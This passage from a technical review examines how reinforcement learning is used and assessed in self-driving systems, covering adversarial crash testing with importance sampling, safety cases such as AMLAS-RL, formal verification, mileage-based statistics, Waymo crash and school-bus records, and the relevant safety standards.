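The AlpaGym repository describes the project as in "early but active development" and gives no results. The best measurements of reinforcement learning in an Alpamayo model come from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper that predates AlpaGym. The full model first learned from up to 80,000 hours of driving, then from 700,000 video segments labelled with explanations. For reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled several explanations and plans for each recorded scene. The simulator never executed these plans, so this stage was not closed-loop.

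The reward had three parts. A large language model graded the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference, a rule-based check tested whether the plan matched the explanation, and further terms covered collisions, jerk and distance from the human driver's path. The researchers' version of GRPO gives each sample a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta(r_i-\bar r)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta(r_j-\bar r)}}$$

and trains the policy to reproduce the samples in proportion to these weights. It therefore nearly ignores a bad plan, whereas standard GRPO makes it less probable. The researchers tested a model with 500 million parameters:

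| Training | Explanation grade | Plan matches explanation | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Also for matching plans | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Also for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The safety reward reduced close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent. When only the explanations were rewarded, they improved but matched the planned driving less often, so an engineer who relied on them to understand the car would have been misled more often.

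The paper's tests in AlpaSim measure the benefit of writing explanations, not of reinforcement learning. In these tests, the rate of close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent over 75 scenes, a difference of less than one scene.

Later comparisons do not show that Alpamayo's training produces an unusually safe driver. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 6.9 per cent of 574 AlpaSim scenes, while a policy a fifth of its size collided in 4.2 per cent. Most of these were rear collisions, which can happen because replayed traffic fails to brake. Counting only front and side collisions, the rates were 1.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.3 per cent for the smaller policy. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which shares its title with Wayve's paper, a policy with 68 million parameters trained only by imitation outscored both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.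 The models differ in too many ways for these results to count against reinforcement learning itself.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says that the next model, Alpamayo 2 Super, was also trained with reinforcement learning, but gives no measurement of what that stage contributed. It also says that AlpaGym includes learned traffic based on CAT-K, so remote vehicles can react during training.

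### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. In the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai calls closed-loop simulation essential for "unlocking powerful techniques like Reinforcement Learning" and says that replaying recorded traffic is insufficient. The 2022 study used replayed traffic, so its results come from an older method than the one Waymo now recommends.

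Waymo also describes an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, covering safety, traffic law and comfort. Its judgements could serve as a reward, but Waymo doesn't say in its description of the Critic whether they do. A separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. According to Waymo, this layer also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. This arrangement resembles Mobileye's split between a learned policy and fixed constraints, except that the checking seems to be partly learned too. Without further details, outsiders can't tell which of the checks carry a guarantee like that of RSS.

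Tesla's release notes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) v14.3, from April 2026, mention reinforcement learning three times. As quoted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, they say that Tesla:

- upgraded the reinforcement-learning stage, which improved driving in "a wide variety of driving scenarios"
- trained on harder examples involving small animals and added rewards for "better proactive safety"
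- improved the handling of traffic lights with hard examples from its fleet

These lines are evidence that Tesla uses reinforcement learning and adjusts its reward for particular situations, but they do not show that the car drives better, because the notes give no test or failure rate for any of the three changes. The only figure, a 20 per cent faster reaction time, comes from a rewritten compiler. The release also changed the vision network, so a measured drop in crashes after the update could not be credited to reinforcement learning.

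The supervised system requires an attentive driver. If the car heads for a red light and the driver brakes, the policy has failed but no crash occurs. The system's crash record therefore reflects the car and driver together, and comparing it with Waymo's driverless record would not isolate the quality of either company's policy.

### Why outsiders cannot trace a crash to reinforcement learning

A fleet's crash record depends on its sensors, maps, training data and runtime checks, and on where and when the cars drive, as well as on reinforcement learning. Measuring the contribution of reinforcement learning would require comparing the same system trained with and without it under the same conditions, as Lu and colleagues did in simulation. Outsiders can't do this for Waymo or Tesla because the companies keep most of the necessary information private, including the reward, the training data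 and the details of the runtime checks.

Individual incidents are just as hard to explain. Suppose a car brakes too late for a dog. The cameras may have missed the dog, or the recordings used for imitation may have contained too few examples of drivers braking for dogs. The reward may have set too small a penalty for hitting one, or reinforcement learning may have made the car drive more hastily in general. The policy may also have planned to brake in time, but a runtime check rejected the plan because another car was close behind. An outside observer can't tell these causes apart. A good safety record is equally hard to interpret, because a runtime check can block a policy's mistakes before anyone notices them.

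Published training details make some failures much easier to explain. The planner in *AXE* can run red lights, and its developers trace this to training labels that omit the state of traffic lights. The Tartu researchers could link their policy's detours around stop lines to a gap in the reward.

For a commercial car, an investigator would need the recorded sensor data, the trajectory the policy proposed and any change the runtime checks made to it. The investigator could then feed the same data to the policy from before reinforcement learning and compare the two trajectories. If the earlier policy would have braked sooner, reinforcement learning becomes a plausible cause. But the recording cannot show whether braking sooner would have prevented the crash, because that depends on how the other road users would have reacted.

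## Training other cars to find a policy's failures

An engineer could estimate a policy's crash rate by counting crashes in normal simulated traffic, but nearly all of that driving would be uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated a car on 400-metre stretches of two-lane motorway, where it crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence, takes about 30 crashes, which means 190 million runs, or 76 million km. Each new version of the policy would need the same number of runs.

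Researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, kept the host vehicle's policy fixed and trained a neural network to decide when a remote vehicle should do something dangerous. This produced far more crashes than normal traffic would, so they used importance sampling to estimate the normal crash rate from these crashes.

### How the correction works

Suppose that in normal traffic a remote car cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and that the host crashes after one cut-in in five. The true crash rate is then 0.00002 per run, so 10,000 runs produce an average of one cut-in and 0.2 crashes. If the simulator raises the cut-in rate to one run out of 10, cut-ins are 1,000 times too common, so each resulting crash counts as 0.001 of a crash. In 10,000 runs, the altered traffic produces an average of 1,000 cut-ins and 200 crashes, which also count as 0.2 crashes.

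The same reasoning works for any behaviour. Let $x$ be everything the remote vehicles do in a run, $P(x)$ its probability in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered traffic. Then

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \sum_x P(x)\Pr(\text{crash}\mid x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\Pr(\text{crash}\mid x)$$

The fraction $P(x)/q(x)$ is the weight of the run. Since $q(x)$ cancels, the expected value of the weighted crash average is the true crash rate, so the estimate is unbiased. This holds for any altered traffic, provided $q(x)$ is above zero for every run that can happen in normal traffic and lead to a crash.

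In the cut-in example, the correction reduces the variance of each run about 1,000-fold, so about 1,500 runs give the precision that would otherwise take 1.5 million. But the variance rises sharply if the altered traffic makes some dangerous behaviour rarer than normal. Suppose hard braking by the car ahead is as common as cutting in and as likely to cause a crash, so the true rate is 0.00004. If the altered traffic concentrates on cut-ins and includes hard braking only once in a million runs, each braking crash counts as 100 crashes. A test of 1,500 runs will almost certainly contain no braking crashes, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one does occur, that single crash raises the estimate to over 1,600 times the true rate.

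Long runs have a similar problem, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. If the changes raise the average squared weight by 5 per cent every tenth of a second, the run's average squared weight grows about 17,000-fold in 20 seconds. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to change the probabilities of only the critical decisions. The others keep their normal probabilities and so have a weight of 1.

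*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) draws the dangerous car's manoeuvres from a mixture of normal and dangerous driving to add protection against overlooked behaviour. If half of the mixture is normal driving, no single decision can have a weight above 2.

### Learning when to act dangerously

In Feng and colleagues' system, a conventional program estimates how likely a crash is within the next second or so, and picks the most threatening remote vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre. The neural network outputs only the probability that the vehicle makes that manoeuvre. All other traffic behaviour follows its normal probabilities.

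Because crashes are rare, training this network has the variance problem that Mobileye identified in 2016. Dense reinforcement learning reduces the variance by deleting every uncritical state from the training data and joining the states that remain. A state is uncritical if no action available to the remote vehicles changes the chance of a crash. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the host brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lane and hit the host. Deleting the 28 uncritical steps in between links the crash directly to the cut-in.

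The deletion doesn't bias the policy gradient. A step in state $s$ with action $a$ contributes $Q(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, where $Q$ is the expected return. If $Q$ has the same value $v$ for every action, the average contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,v\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = v\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Uncritical steps therefore add only noise. If they are as noisy as the other steps, which the researchers consider realistic early in training, deleting them removes 99.3 per cent of the steps and about 99.3 per cent of the variance.

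The researchers tested this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for each crash. PPO learned nothing useful from the full data, but when they deleted the uncritical states and changed nothing else, it learned to cause more crashes.

To estimate a crash rate, the network needs a different reward:

$$r = -\,I\; W_\pi\; W_b$$

$I$ is 1 if the host crashes and 0 otherwise. $W_\pi$ is the run's weight under the policy being trained, and $W_b$ is its weight under the policy that collects the data. Crashes with large weights therefore receive the largest penalties. The network can reduce these penalties by making such crashes more common in the test, which lowers their weights and makes the estimate more precise.

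If the network collects its own training data, it can score well on this reward by avoiding the crashes that are hard to estimate, because a crash that never occurs in the data carries no penalty. When the researchers tried this, the network underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the data with a fixed policy that carried out the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01.

### The measured speed-up

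The table shows how many runs each method needs for an estimate within 30 per cent of the true rate.

| Test | Normal traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
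| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first test, the host crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough.

To check the correction, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million runs in normal traffic. The two methods agreed, within their precision, on the rate, type and severity of crashes. The comparison by type is rough, though, because the normal runs could have contained only about 37 crashes.

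The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban streets of Mcity, both test sites in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which received the real car's position by radio and sent back theirs, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. Software also drew the simulated cars into the camera images, but the driving system took their positions from the radio messages. The tests therefore covered planning and control, but not the sensors' ability to detect other cars.

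The speed-ups on the tracks are not comparable with those in simulation. Testing with the full traffic model was expected to take around 10,000 laps, which was too many, so the researchers used a simpler model based on a randomised version of IDM. Much of the extra speed-up probably comes from this change. The resulting crash rates describe the car's performance in the simplified traffic, not on real roads.

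*TeraSim* (2025) builds the method into a traffic simulator and uses it to look for unknown failures, including ones that require several unlikely events in a row. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes another way to reduce testing, by choosing a small set of cases that statistically represents all the situations a car may meet.

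### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An adversary rewarded only for causing crashes can learn to cause ones the host cannot avoid. In one crash caused by Feng and colleagues' eight-car network, one car cut in from the front right, another moved across from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, surrounding the host. When the goal is to estimate a crash rate, importance weights make such a crash count for little, because three drivers rarely do this at once. Many other adversarial tests count crashes without weighting them, so they don't distinguish unavoidable crashes from those caused by a fault in the policy.

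Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often this happens. For every crash, they replayed the adversary's path exactly and replaced the host's driving with a model of a careful, competent driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The model follows the host's original path but controls its own braking. If it avoids the crash, the researchers attribute the crash to the policy under test. They compared three earlier kinds of adversary with their own, called CARS.

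| Adversary | Crashes the careful driver avoids | Time steps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS, simpler motion model | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Motion counts as implausible if the adversary accelerates or brakes at more than 7 m/s², or exceeds a limit on jerk or sideways acceleration. By this standard, more than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes are poor evidence of a fault in the policy.

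The share of crashes that count as avoidable depends on the driver model used as the standard, however. A Japanese model of a careful driver avoids 79.7 per cent of the CARS crashes and RSS avoids 97.1 per cent, while 73.8 per cent are avoidable under all three models. All three respond only by braking, so a crash that braking could not prevent counts as unavoidable even if a driver could have steered round the other car. This may be why the careful driver from the UN regulation avoided only 57.5 per cent of the CARS crashes at German roundabouts.

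Xiao and colleagues describe avoidability as part of the adversary's objective, but their published reward formula has no term for it. The adversary is rewarded for approaching the host and for hitting it, and the researchers check avoidability afterwards. The high share of avoidable crashes is probably due more to the motion model, which learns from recorded traffic before reinforcement learning starts, than to the reward. With the simpler motion model, the share fell by half. An explicit avoidability term would give the collision bonus only when the host crashes and the careful driver does not.

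*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives its adversary a higher reward for an early collision, on the grounds that early collisions are more critical and harder to avoid. A separate penalty discourages physically implausible or unnatural driving, but a natural cut-in can still happen too late for any driver to brake in time.

Realism terms usually penalise departures from normal traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) does this with a KL divergence, which SPACeR also uses to keep self-play close to human driving.

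Other researchers use records of real crashes, partly because hand-written objectives can make the traffic less natural, a risk noted in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). In *RCG* (2025), an adversary grounded in crash data produced more near misses and more collisions initiated by the host than the same method without the data. The simulated crashes still differ from real ones. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), an emergency response occurred in 22 per cent of simulated cases with the crash records and 12 per cent without them, compared with 32 per cent in reality.

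*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) presents an avoidability check that takes less computation. It uses the host's motion in the last two seconds before impact to estimate whether a generic controller would have had enough room or time to avoid the collision. The paper describes the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

Avoidability also matters when adversaries are used to train a policy, because a policy can learn little from a crash that no action would have prevented. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that policies trained only on solvable scenarios performed better than those trained with unrestricted adversaries. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a related result from Feng's former colleagues, who trained on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and each one shows how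 a car avoided a crash. The announcement claims a 90 per cent improvement in safety at Mcity, but gives no crash rates to support it.

### What the tests can miss

The accuracy of a crash-rate estimate depends on the accuracy of its model of normal traffic. If cut-ins are twice as common as the model assumes, each crash in the first example should count as 0.002, and the true rate is twice the estimate. Running more simulations would reduce the estimate's random error but would not correct this bias.

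Such models can match some real statistics. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km in simulated traffic at one roundabout, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. This supports the model for traffic with only human drivers, but people may behave differently around an autonomous car, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected in 2017.

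The adversary also only makes failures more common if they depend on something it controls. Feng and colleagues varied how other vehicles move, and they say a complete test would also vary conditions such as weather, road furniture and digital information. Rare failures with other causes are no more likely to appear than in an ordinary test.

If a software fault made the Lincoln crash once in 100,000 laps of the motorway track, whatever the other cars did, the chance of it appearing in 156 laps would be less than 0.2 per cent. The researchers' figures imply an estimated rate of about one crash in 830,000 laps, so the fault would make the true rate about nine times the estimate.

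## The safety case for a learned driving policy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Simulated crash rates, track tests and accident records can all serve as evidence, but each covers only some of the ways a car can fail. The developer has to explain how the combined evidence supports the safety claim and which failures it doesn't cover.

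Suppose a developer claims that its car gives way to pedestrians at crosswalks in one city by day. The argument might be that the sensors detect pedestrians early enough, that the policy brakes for every pedestrian detected, and that the brakes work. Each of these smaller claims has its own evidence, such as 1,000 simulated crossings for the policy. That evidence depends on assumptions, such as that simulated pedestrians walk like real ones. The simulated pedestrians in the Tartu tests never slowed down or turned back, so a reviewer could reject the developer's claim even after accepting every test result.

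### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in eight unsafe zones. The six stages are:

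1. *Scoping.* The team sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.
2. *Requirements for the learned component.* The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged. The team notes that the last two can conflict with reaching the goal.
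3. *Data management.* Supervised learning needs datasets at this stage, while AMLAS-RL needs three plans. The training plan specifies the simulator, random positions for all objects and an initial 500 episodes. The internal test plan specifies 1,000 random trials. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers may not see.
4. *Learning.* The developers train the policy with DDPG, the algorithm Wayve used in 2018. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 points per step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The developers record this reward in a log.
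5. *Verification.* The second team runs 500 random trials and 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also checks a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy as part of the full system and log the sequence of events before each failure.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
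| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 per mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 trials near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Simplified model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle would have been approved on the random trials alone, but it missed the first two requirements near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3, and the vehicle is never deployed.

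Even the random trials are weaker evidence than they look. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 4 points, so the true success rate could be below 57 per cent. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the table gives only an average. If half the missions spent no steps in the zones and half spent 31, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would exceed the limit.

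The simplified model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each state specifies whether the vehicle is travelling, has crashed or has reached the goal, along with its remaining energy and its distance from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimates the probabilities from 5,000 more trials. For example, if the vehicle was in a state 200 times and crashed on the next step 10 times, the transition from that state to a crash gets a probability of 0.05. A program called PRISM then calculates how likely the chain is to end at the goal or in a crash.

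The calculation is exact for the chain, but the chain leaves out the vehicle's heading and its distance from the goal. A vehicle driving towards the obstacle can therefore share a state with one driving away from it. The published formulas also appear to swap the codes for arriving and crashing, so that, as written, they require a crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the results fit the intended meaning, but a model checker given the formulas as printed would test the wrong property without warning.

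This example uses a toy vehicle in a world with no traffic and treats the simulator as a perfect copy of reality. A road vehicle would need evidence about sensor errors, other drivers, pedestrians, weather, hardware faults, remote assistance staff and its own runtime checks. Its permitted crash rate would be many thousands of times lower than 10 per cent per trip, so a few hundred random trials would provide almost no evidence that it met that limit, and the developer would need accelerated testing.

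### What a solver can prove about a trained network

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network never does something unsafe anywhere in a chosen set of inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the most mature version, which examines one decision at a time. The engineer specifies a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of unsafe outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, and the solver determines whether

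$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} \;\text{ such that }\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

where $f$ is the policy network. For example, $\mathcal{X}$ might be every sensor reading within half a metre of "stationary car 15 metres ahead", and $\mathcal{Y}$ might be "accelerate". If the solver finds such an $x$, the engineer gets a concrete case to investigate. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every reading in the set, which no number of tests can do.

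A tiny invented network shows how this works. It turns a single input $x$, between 0 and 2, into an acceleration:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose any acceleration $y$ above 1.5 m/s² is unsafe. A fast solver bounds the two terms separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but the upper bound of 2 is too loose to rule out an unsafe acceleration, so the solver splits the input range and bounds $y$ on each part. For inputs from 0 to 1, $y$ lies between 0 and 1. For inputs from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2, it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. None of these bounds exceeds 1.5, so no input in the range can produce an unsafe acceleration.

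This took three pieces for one input. Halving the range of each of the toy vehicle's 48 sensor readings once would produce 281 trillion pieces, and the camera policy Alberti has 62,208 image inputs. Good solvers choose their splits carefully, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. The benchmarks in the survey use small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and balancing a pole. On one aircraft task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. A sampling method took 0.3 seconds, but found only about 90 per cent of those inputs and had a small error rate.

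The proof also applies only to the inputs the engineer chose. It does not cover sensor errors, such as placing a stationary car 40 metres away when it is 15 metres away. It also does not cover the combined effect of successive decisions. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a test at every time step and still cause an accident through small errors that add up.

Proving that a whole drive is safe requires a model of how the car and its surroundings move. Reachability analysis can then use the model to compute the set of states they could reach, but it overestimates this set a little at each step. Over a long drive, the set may include crashes that could never happen.

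Interacting traffic makes this much harder because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of road users. The survey's multi-agent formulation covers only cooperative teams whose policies are all known. Human drivers' policies are unknown, and allowing for everything a driver might do produces the same overcautious reachable sets as some runtime checks. Memory in the learned policy adds another difficulty because the solver must work out which internal states real driving can produce. Attention, which did well in V-Max, breaks the piecewise-linear structure that many solvers depend on.

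For now, formal proofs are more useful for small parts of the system than for the whole policy. An engineer might verify a small runtime check, or search for inputs that make a small network fail and add them to its training data.

### What miles without a fatal crash can show

Driving on real roads avoids the need for a model of traffic. If fatal crashes occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

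$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Federal estimates put the US road death rate at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in 2024. If each death counts as one event, a self-driving car would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides a closer comparison. In the four urban areas where Waymo's driverless cars operated between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-motorway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million. A fleet with the human rate would still have had a 33 per cent chance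 of no fatal crashes over that distance.

Showing a rate below 2.2 per 100 million miles would take 136 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet with half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. Waymo reports 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025. That distance would give an upper bound of 1.8 per 100 million miles if it included no fatal crash, and 2.8 if it included one, whoever caused it.

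The formula also assumes a constant rate, but the rate may change when the developer retrains the policy. Strictly, a new policy starts with zero miles. The developer can use the previous policy's record as evidence for the new one only if they can show that the new one drives at least as safely.

Suppose retraining changes the car's behaviour in only one mile in 1,000, but the new policy has a fatal crash every 100,000 of those miles. This adds one fatal crash per 100 million miles overall, nearly half the human rate. Engineers can look for such changes by running both policies on recorded scenes and examining the scenes where their actions differ. But the recordings come from the old policy's driving, and the new policy may get into situations that the old one avoided. A change to the reward can also affect every mile. If the reward for progress is increased, for instance, the car may follow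 other vehicles more closely everywhere.

Miles driven before retraining are still good evidence about parts that retraining doesn't change, such as the brakes and any sensors whose software stays the same. They are weaker evidence about the runtime checks, because a more aggressive driving policy will rely on those checks more often.

### The insurance institute's count of Waymo's crashes

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. But companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case.

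After duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes of cars under manual control were removed, 736 crashes from several companies remained. Of these, 159 were judged to be definitely or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
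|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Ran into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result looks robust. Human drivers with the same mileage in each city would have had about 192 crashes, so Waymo's rate is still 67 per cent lower. The main weakness is that the researchers relied on their own judgement to exclude 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. But they would have to have wrongly excluded 128 of those to eliminate the difference.

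They consider their method conservative, partly because police were involved in only 68 per cent of the crashes they judged definitely reportable. But police were also involved in 16 per cent of those they judged too minor. Their percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement in the whole sample, more than the 159 they counted, so this check does not show that the method is conservative.

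The injury figure is harder to interpret because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that a rate below this average doesn't make a car "safe". The results cover Waymo's cars on roads other than motorways up to 2024. Other companies don't publish the mileage needed for a comparison.

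About 80 per cent of Waymo's miles date from 2024, but the record spans four years of development. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar reductions, and conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety as the technology changed. This supports trust in Waymo's process for releasing software, and may be the best evidence that earlier releases can provide for a new policy, but it doesn't prove that the next release will be safe. Waymo also keeps most details of its training private, so the record can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

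### A reference driver for conflicts

Waymo (2026) assesses whether the car could have avoided a particular crash, which a crash rate doesn't show, by using a model of a careful, competent human driver. Waymo developed the model, ReD (Reference Driver), with Delft University of Technology. Its earlier model, NIEON, mainly predicts when an attentive driver would react. ReD also predicts how the driver would brake or swerve, whereas the careful-driver model from the UN regulation only includes braking.

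Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the underlying model works:

1. The modelled driver estimates another car's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that grows.
2. It imagines several paths the other car might take, and favours those that obey traffic norms until the car breaks one.
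3. It accumulates "surprise" when its present plan looks likely to end badly.
4. When the surprise passes a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best, weighing crashes and safety margins against speed, lane position and effort.

The threshold produces a human-like delay, without which the model reacted much too early. The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand to match people in two kinds of conflict, then tested the model without further adjustment on a third, in which another car turned right into the driver's lane. In that test, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

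Like most human participants in the original experiment, the model usually crashed when an oncoming car drifted straight towards it, colliding in 82 per cent of 64 runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52 per cent.

That is a success for a model of human behaviour, but it makes the model harder to use as a safety standard. A driverless car could crash in most such encounters and still meet that standard. This may be fair for deciding blame, but a car with faster reactions should do better. The published tests also involve only one other vehicle, which never responds to the driver, so it is still unclear whether the model gives sensible results in busy traffic.

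### School buses and other failures without a crash

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the 2025–26 school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). An illegal pass without a collision does not count toward a crash rate, even if a child has just crossed the road.

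In November 2025, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates had resolved the issue. School Bus Fleet reported that the district counted five violations after that. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for another software update. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed another bus in Austin, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further case in March. The safety researcher Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. A safety case therefore needs fresh evidence after an update, even one meant to make the car safer.

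The January failure involved a remote assistant as well as the driving policy. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) reports preliminary findings that the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A safety case that covered only the neural network would have missed this failure. A comparison with human drivers might have made it seem acceptable, because five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

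Counting illegal passes of school buses per mile would mean little, because most miles include no stopped school bus. The developer would have to report how often its cars encounter one and how often they stop and stay stopped. Emergency scenes need a similar count, because a driverless car can delay a fire engine without hitting anything.

A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists it as a child crossing between junctions. The collision adds one injury to a crash rate, but a safety case also has to address whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, which ReD is meant to help determine.

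### What the standards and regulators require

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence for the whole vehicle and its operation, but sets no maximum crash rate. The case must be kept up to date, so a developer who retrains a policy must review every argument that relied on the old one.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot cope with low sun. The Tartu policy's detour around the stop line is another example. Developers must test known dangerous situations and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including their safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use.

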